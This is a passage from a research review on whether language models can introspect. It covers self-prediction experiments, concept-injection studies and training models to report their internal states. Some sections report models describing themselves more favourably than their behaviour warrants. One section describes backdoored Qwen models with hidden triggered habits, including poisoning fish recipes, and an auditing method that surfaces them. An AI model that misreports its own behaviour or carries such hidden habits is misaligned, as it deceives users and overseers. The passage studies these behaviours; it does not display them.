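| Source of the prediction | From a description | From the exact questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
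| Other models, asked about themselves (averaged) | +0.10 | +0.35 |

The model predicted its own behaviour better when given a record of how it had behaved in other conditions, but it had no advantage over a separate model given the same record. The model scored +0.19 and the separate model scored +0.28. Predictions based on the average behaviour of the other models scored +0.53.

The gap between +0.24 and +0.35 overstates how badly the models did, because averaging many answers cancels out their individual errors. A fairer test compares each model's answers with the behaviour of each model separately, including its own. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of others, a self-advantage of just +0.02. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the other models' behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still correlated weakly with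 its own behaviour (+0.12), which is slightly better evidence of self-knowledge. But that correlation could come from reading the questions well in a way that the other models' average behaviour did not capture.

Models rated themselves more favourably than they rated AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they put their own rate higher. This looks like a learned habit of flattering self-description. A model's claim that it would never lie under pressure is therefore weak evidence about that model and somewhat biased evidence about AI systems.

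The leading models' reports were not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models, although the uncertainty was wide enough to allow a modest improvement. In the tests of agents, models saw only the opening situation, so some of their errors may come from the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction. This difficulty can't explain the results on the simpler tests, where models saw everything that defined a condition.

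Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour. If a model learns from its record that it gives in to pushback 30% of the time, but the training lowers the real rate to 20%, a prediction of 30% would be accurate only for its old behaviour. In Binder and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour, though they were still usually wrong. The difference makes sense if models predict single answers by simulating them. A model's computation for one prompt doesn't contain its rate of giving in across hundreds of conversations, so the model can only state a rate it has learned or guessed.

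### Stated reasons and questionnaires

A model can predict its choices well and still be wrong about what drives them. Freedman and Toni had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most. From 400 training problems on each topic, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

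log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β_f × (A's level − B's level on attribute *f*)

Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety has a weight of 0.7. If drug A is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety, efficacy contributes +1.2 and safety −1.4. With the other attributes equal and β₀ at zero, the formula predicts that the model will choose drug B and that safety will decide the choice.

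This formula correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. In 61.0% of cases, the model named the same attribute that the formula identified. Many of the mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed nearly equally. The named attribute differed from the identified one in 42% of those cases, but in only 11% of cases where one attribute clearly dominated.

To see which was right, Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. So the models could partly identify what drove their choices, but a simple formula fitted to those choices often did so more accurately. An outsider with enough examples could fit the same formula.

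Questionnaires compare models with each other instead of comparing situations. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of AI systems, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and had 25 models answer each one 30 times. The answers were consistent and grouped into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary responses from the models. People rated a sample of these for the same traits, and other language models rated all 2,500.

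The human and AI ratings of behaviour agreed reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though with just 25 models even that figure is uncertain. For caution, where raters saw the clearest differences between models, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. A model's description of itself can thus be stable yet almost unrelated to how it differs from other models.

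### Cases where models do better

Models can sometimes describe themselves accurately without having been trained on the description. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 invented decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. The researchers gave each decision-maker random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and trained the models on 50 choices per decision-maker. The training data never included the weights.

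The models learned to choose accordingly. In new sessions, they then reported how heavily they would weigh each attribute, without first making a choice that they could inspect. The reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For untrained versions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result. After the models were trained on correct reports for half of the decision-makers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became better at reporting weights that the researchers had not taught them.

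These reports are impressive, but they may be about Macbeth rather than the model itself. A model that has learned that Macbeth likes high ceilings can use that same first-order belief to choose flats for him and to say how much he cares about ceilings. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected or whether training them to choose had also taught them to report. They did not train a second model on the first one's choices and ask it how much each feature mattered, which would have shown whether the knowledge was private.

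Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, compared models with each other without any special training. The tasks included predicting a particular word of the model's own response, identifying which of five similar questions had produced it, and writing clues from which a fresh copy of the model could guess a secret word. On average, models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (*p* = 0.021). But the other models had not studied the target's behaviour, so they were not equally informed.

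Naphade and colleagues had GPT-5.2 choose between two actions in ethical dilemmas, first without reasoning and then after reasoning at length. When it was asked to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning, its predictions were closer to that choice than its immediate answers were. So it was not just reporting its first reaction. But being asked for a prediction may have made it think more carefully about the dilemma, and not necessarily about itself. The researchers found some support for this in another model, Qwen3-32B, which drew more evenly on the text of the dilemma when asked to predict itself.

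Researchers can also train a model to report behaviour it would otherwise leave out. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) worked with versions of Qwen3-14B that had hidden habits, such as switching to French after a trigger or adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. They compared each model's activations on its training data with its activations on ordinary text. They then trained a small add-on to keep the distinctive part of the training-data activations active while the model answered general questions about itself that never mentioned the habit.

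The resulting reports revealed the habit in all seven cases, while an earlier method's results ranged from near-perfect to complete failure. Some reports also described wider misbehaviour that was not obvious from the training data. The method is useful for auditing, but the researchers had to find the relevant pattern and push the model towards it. As with a probe, outsiders had located what the model then described, so its success is not evidence that the unmodified model knew about its habits.

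### What a self-advantage would show

If a model did predict itself better than any equally informed outsider, it would have privileged access to something, but that need not be a belief about its beliefs. To predict the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model needs only to produce "Fuji" internally and pick out the "u". Its advantage over the outsider is that it can complete the sentence in its own way and use the result. Similarly, a model asked whether it would say that the incumbent will win can judge her chances and report the result, as Shoemaker's George would. Its prediction would be better than an outsider's because it can use its own first-order beliefs to answer.

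Wrong predictions can be more revealing than correct ones, because a model that successfully simulated its answer would not make them. The table shows what we would expect from each of three ways of making a prediction.

| How the model makes the prediction | Compared with an equally informed outsider | After training changes its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| It simulates its answer | Better, if the two models answer differently | The prediction follows the new behaviour |
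| It consults a stored view of itself | Better only if that view contains private information | The prediction describes the old behaviour until the view changes |
| It relies on a general view of AI systems | No better | The prediction stays the same unless that view changes |

A model that keeps predicting its old behaviour may have a false belief about itself, but in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments that belief would be about what the model does rather than what it believes. A model can misjudge how often it gives in to pushback without being mistaken about what it believes, because it may give in only to please the user.

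Researchers could look for a false belief about a belief by using a model's bets to estimate how sure it is of a claim, then training it on new evidence that changes those bets. In separate sessions, they would ask it to predict how it would bet and to stake points on that prediction. If it predicted its old bets, it might be relying on an outdated view of how sure it is. The stakes are needed because a trained habit of describing itself in a certain way could affect what the model says without affecting what it risks.

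As a comparison, the researchers could describe the same training to the model as something that had happened to another system, and ask it to predict that system's bets. If the model made the same mistake there, it would probably be underestimating what such training does to AI systems in general. If it made the mistake only about itself, and the mistake also led it to pay for information it no longer needed, the result would be much harder to explain without a belief about its own belief.

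## Reports of altered internal states: self-monitoring or a sense that something is unusual?

A model may predict its own answer by working the answer out, which requires no belief about itself. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing something inside the model that the text does not reveal, then asking the model whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He added the pattern for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations, a form of activation steering he calls *concept injection*.

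In concept injection, the model's answer is still a self-report, but the experimenters can check it because they know which concept they added and when. If a model instead says in ordinary conversation that it is thinking about bread, nothing shows whether this is true.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to find the pattern for "bread". He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He injected a pattern while the model read the question and replied on some trials, and injected nothing on others.

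He counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, said that it noticed something and named the right concept. It also had to report noticing something before it mentioned the concept. Otherwise a model steered towards bread, for example, could notice from its own reply that it kept mentioning bread.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models. The ranges for Qwen and Llama show how much the results depended on which of the network's layers received the injection.

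| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B, fairly weak injection | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B before post-training | 39.5% to 41.7% | – | 42.3% |

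The other released Claude models also gave essentially no false alarms but succeeded less often than the two Opus models. Versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes gave many false alarms. The last row shows why false alarms matter. Before *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma answered yes as often without an injection as with one.

An injection might make a model say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. The model might also say yes because that lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. But it still detected 18% of injections when Lindsey let it talk about a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing. Its other remarks, such as calling one injected thought "overly intense",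 are harder to believe because the experiment cannot confirm them.

### Disowning a word

Lindsey also tested whether models use such information without being asked to look inward. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said the word was an accident. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often if he had injected the pattern for bread while it read the sentence, but not if he injected the pattern after the forced reply.

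The model therefore seems to check the word against its earlier activations and not just against the text. Of Lindsey's tests, this one comes closest to Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which a subject evaluates its own act by inferring what led to it. But the injection may also have made the sentence seem related to bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable reply. Opus 4.1 could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection had not replaced what it read. A sentence can suggest bread without containing the word, though, and a belief about the sentence would be enough to explain the answer.

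### Privileged access and second-order computation

Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without that dependence running through the model's earlier output. He also requires a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model must represent the thought *as a thought* before reporting it. If a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", it may reply "I am thinking about love" without meeting this last requirement, merely because it started the sentence and "love" was the most likely way to end it. Lindsey says that his experiments do not directly show that models form such a representation.

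Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make two demands of any evidence for introspection. One is privileged access. Let *y* be the fact the model has to report, *t* the text it reads and *h* its activations. Then *t* should reveal little about *y*, and *h* should reveal a lot:

*I*(*t*; *y*) is low and *I*(*h*; *y*) is high

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Concept injection meets this condition by design. If an experimenter injects a concept on half the trials and keeps the text the same, the text reveals nothing about which trials those are, while the activations could reveal up to one bit.

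The other requirement Singh and colleagues set is second-order computation, which means the computation has to be *about* another of the system's states or processes. Using activations is not enough, because every layer of a network takes the previous layer's activations as its input. For example, nobody calls it introspection when a model classifies a film review as positive, though the model also gets that answer from its activations.

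They give an example of a mechanism that has access to internal states without being clearly second-order. Suppose that steering makes the activations larger, and that large activations directly make the model more likely to output "my activations were altered". To use invented numbers, the activations at some layer might normally have a length of 100. An injected pattern of length 50 at right angles to them raises this to √(100² + 50²) ≈ 112. A rule that outputs "altered" whenever the length exceeds 110 would catch every such injection, and nobody could apply it by reading the text. But the rule works like any other feature detector in the network, and calling it self-monitoring doesn't further explain what it does.

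An experimenter could test what such a rule tracks by varying the length and the alteration separately. An odd sentence might produce a length of 115 with no injection, and the experimenter could inject a pattern and then shrink the result back to 100. A model that says "altered" in the first case but not the second is responding to length. Singh and colleagues would also be more impressed by the signal if it covered other kinds of abnormal processing, or if the model used it to hedge its answers.

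### A push from the prompt alone

Singh and colleagues suspected that models in Lindsey's experiment were detecting anything unusual, whatever its source. They added trials on which they left the activations alone and began the prompt with a passage telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up constantly. A model that detects anything unusual should respond to this passage as well as to an injection, whereas one that monitors its activations for tampering should report only the injection.

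They first let the models report either an injected thought or nothing. Like Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B made a fair number of detections and gave few false alarms, but they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. The table shows how often three other models reported an injected thought.

| Model | Nothing changed | Activations changed | Prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
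| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma was over four times as likely to report an injected thought when given only a pushy prompt as when a thought had really been injected.

When "prompt manipulation" was added as a third answer, no model reliably distinguished it from injection. Qwen3 32B and Qwen2.5 72B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Llama 3.1 8B spread its answers almost evenly across the three options. Llama 3.1 70B was near chance with one wording of the task. With another, it correctly identified 40.2% of real injections but labelled 37.6% of them prompt manipulation.

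These results show that success with two answers is not evidence of self-monitoring in these models, but they are weaker evidence that the models lack it. A model can recognise the prompt-only trials by reading the prompt, yet with the second wording Llama 3.1 70B missed 72% of them, so part of its trouble was with a task that needs no self-knowledge. Conversely, a model could pass without self-monitoring by reading the prompt for signs of manipulation and labelling any other oddity an injection. Singh and colleagues accept that knowing where a signal came from is neither necessary nor sufficient for second-order computation.

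The layer where they injected the patterns may matter too. They used the settings at which each model detected injections best, which for Llama 3.1 70B meant layer 2 of 80. Opus 4.1 did best about two thirds of the way through the network. An injection at layer 2 is so close to the input that it may act much like a change of wording, which would make the two hard to tell apart.

Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders cannot access those models' activations. But the prompt-only trials don't need this access, so anyone who can prompt a Claude model could check how often it wrongly reports an injected thought in response to an insistent prompt.

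### Reporting which belief is stronger

A model that notices bread in its activations does not yet have a belief about a belief. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) come closer by asking models to report the strength of competing beliefs. In one example, they told the model that according to the BBC the capital of France is New York, and then asked it what the capital is. They measured how strongly "Paris" and "New York" each figured in the model's activations while it reasoned before answering.

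They take the activations from one layer at one step and insert them into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the text that follows mentions Paris, they count Paris as present. The *belief dominance* of Paris is

number of layers and steps where Paris is present / (number of layers × number of steps)

A model with 80 layers that takes 100 steps has 8,000 places to check. If Paris is present in 2,000 of them and New York in 1,200, their scores are 0.25 and 0.15, and Paris dominates. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues steered Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B towards one of the candidates, the models gave the intended answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. So whatever the score measures is connected with what the model says next, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires.

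A belief dominance score may still fail to measure degree of belief. It records how readily the network produces the word "Paris", and a model can produce that word readily without believing that Paris is the capital of anything. Averaging over all of the reasoning reduces this problem, because a passing mention then has little effect on the score.

To test for monitoring, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the scores into three groups, showed a model 30 labelled examples and had it predict the label for a new one. The models often did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models can monitor and report their own beliefs.

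Singh and colleagues tried to predict the same labels without using the beliefs. Their classifiers used only the network's representations of two names, such as the true answer and the suggested one, from before it had processed them in context. The table gives accuracy with the three groups balanced, so guessing would score 33%.

| Source of the prediction | Llama, true answer | Llama, suggested answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, suggested answer |
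|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's report | 47% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Classifier: subject and suggested answer | 49% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| Classifier: true and suggested answers | 50% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

Singh and colleagues suggest that the label can be predicted from the names because some names are much more common than others. A model trained on millions of mentions of Paris should retain what it learned about Paris more firmly than the birthplace of an obscure painter, and an outsider could guess this. The comparison with the classifiers shows that the models could have performed as well as they did without any private information, which is enough to undermine the claim of privileged access. It does not show that the models relied on the names, and it was not quite equal, since the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30.

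As further evidence, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues reported that when they injected the pattern for the suggested answer, the model predicted a higher score for that answer and a lower one for its rival. Singh and colleagues reply that if the model computes its prediction from the names, changing how it represents a name will change the prediction too. That seems right, and it limits what any such injection can prove. Steinmetz Yalon and her co-author Mor Geva supplied the data for this critique and answered questions about their method, but they do not seem to have published a reply.

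A fairer test would keep the whole prompt fixed, including the names, and use only the variation between runs. If Paris dominates in one run and New York in another, a model cannot work out from the prompt which city dominated in a given run. To report this accurately, it would need information about the run itself, although it might still get that by reading its own reasoning.

### Noticing without knowing what

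Lederman and Mahowald examined cases where models noticed an injection but named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models could dimly perceive the injected concept, their wrong guesses should resemble it, such as "cake" or "flour" for bread.

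Correct guesses may not come from perceiving the thought either, since a model steered towards bread tends to talk about bread. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering before Qwen began its reply, it named the concept much less often. In another experiment, they inserted the concept's name into the model's side of the conversation early on. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, and naming rose more than detection at every layer. They conclude that a model detects that something is unusual but identifies the concept by other means.

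Their controls also show that the detections are fragile. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where it said yes more often about itself, 29% of the time it claimed under strong steering to feel as though it had hands. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it agreed 16.3% of the time. Both rates were lower than the rate for the original question at that layer, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real.

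If they are right, the signal could be about the model's own processing and still fall far short of a belief about a belief. A system that believes it is only 60% sure of the election result has to represent *which* belief is weak, and a signal that is the same for bread, justice and Zurich could not provide that information.

### What happens inside the network

Behaviour alone cannot show whether an alarm of this kind is second-order, so Singh and colleagues also ask for evidence about mechanisms. Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, looked for such evidence in Gemma 3 27B.

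Macar and colleagues first ruled out the simple explanation that some concepts' patterns happen to point in a direction that makes the model say yes. If so, pushing the activations one way along a line might trigger a yes, but pushing them the opposite way should not. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and pushed the activations in both directions along the line between them. In 23.3% of pairs, both pushes triggered a detection.

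They then traced a circuit with two parts. The first consists of features in the layers soon after the injection, which they call *evidence carriers* and which respond to disturbances in many different directions. The second consists of later features, the *gates*, which make the model say "no" by default. The more strongly the evidence carriers respond, the more they suppress the gates. Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

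This is better evidence than any rate of detection, because it shows that the model has a specialised check on its processing and not just a bias towards answering yes. A second-order account needs such a check. But the circuit also looks like a version of the rule that outputs "altered" above a limit, with many measurements instead of one. Singh and colleagues point out that the work does not establish whether the signal represents the model's state or merely responds to it.

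Training affects how readily the signal reaches the model's answer. Another model, OLMo, gained the ability through *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, but not through training on the better responses alone. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

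That apparently huge improvement in self-knowledge could come from applying a lower threshold to the same signal, which would make Gemma say yes more often without getting any better at distinguishing when yes is correct. In signal detection terms, the later figures give a *d*′ of about 1.8. The earlier *d*′ is undefined because there were no false alarms, but it would be about 1.85 if the true false-alarm rate was one in a thousand. Macar and colleagues also trained a small fixed addition to the activations that raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false alarms. A lower threshold explains that result less easily.

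*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) shows that detecting an altered internal state may require very little. The researchers disturbed the activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. Early in training, a simple probe could find the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of training, without any post-training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. Even in networks with random weights, a probe found the disturbed sentence 31.5% of the time, against 11.5% when there was no disturbance.

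So almost any method can detect a strong injection, and a model that learns to report one has not necessarily learned to inspect itself more broadly. Accuracy also depended on which layer the researchers disturbed. The fully trained model scored 89.6% at layer 0 but only 37.7% at layer 6.

### Controlling and learning to report internal states

If models could monitor their internal states, they might also be able to control them. Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while *not* thinking about them, and found that the internal pattern for aquariums was stronger when models were told to think about them. But the instruction mentions aquariums, so ordinary processing of the word could produce the difference.

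Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed that clue in September. Their models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and had to maximise a score they received each time, without being told what it measured. The score came from a probe on the models' activations, for instance one that estimated how positive the sentence was. The researchers made 120 comparisons, half of the probe's output and half of the models' own judgements of the sentence, such as whether it was positive or negative. Forty-five showed a significant difference in the right direction, but the effects were small and varied between models and topics. This does not show that models lack such control. Success would not have required a higher-order belief either, since a system can learn by trial and error to raise a score without representing what it is changing.

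Two studies from October trained models on tasks where accurate reports could emerge. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had small models state how active one of their own artificial neurons was. After ordinary training the reports were accurate, but when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with another, the reports for many neurons did not reflect the new value. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other signals that usually went with it, much as Singh and colleagues' classifiers estimated belief dominance from names.

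Tang and colleagues then included such replacements in the training, and the reports came to depend on the neuron itself. They also tested the models on natural values, because a model that can report only inserted values may just be detecting an anomaly. These results strengthen the case that a model can have privileged access to an internal state. They give less support to a second-order account, which Tang and colleagues say they were not testing. The skill did not transfer to neurons or layers absent from the training, whereas a general ability to monitor oneself presumably would.

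Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, reused the invented decision-makers from Plunkett and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose as these characters would, for example picking washing machines for Gregor Samsa, but never trained it to describe the characters' preferences. Early in training, its choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its descriptions of those preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

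To see what had changed, they trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character, with one model starting from the early stage and the other from the late stage. They scored how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to describing. The two sets of scores had a similarity of 0.34 in the models that described their choices accurately, compared with 0.08 in the others. Accurate reports therefore seem to use the same stored information as the choices, which makes them more trustworthy than reports that are right by coincidence.

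Yet a first-order account also predicts this, since the model could use a single belief about what Samsa likes for both tasks. A second-order account requires a further state between the belief and the report. Researchers could search for activations that, when altered, change the description but not the choices. They would also have to show that those activations represent the model's own preferences rather than a separate guess about Samsa.
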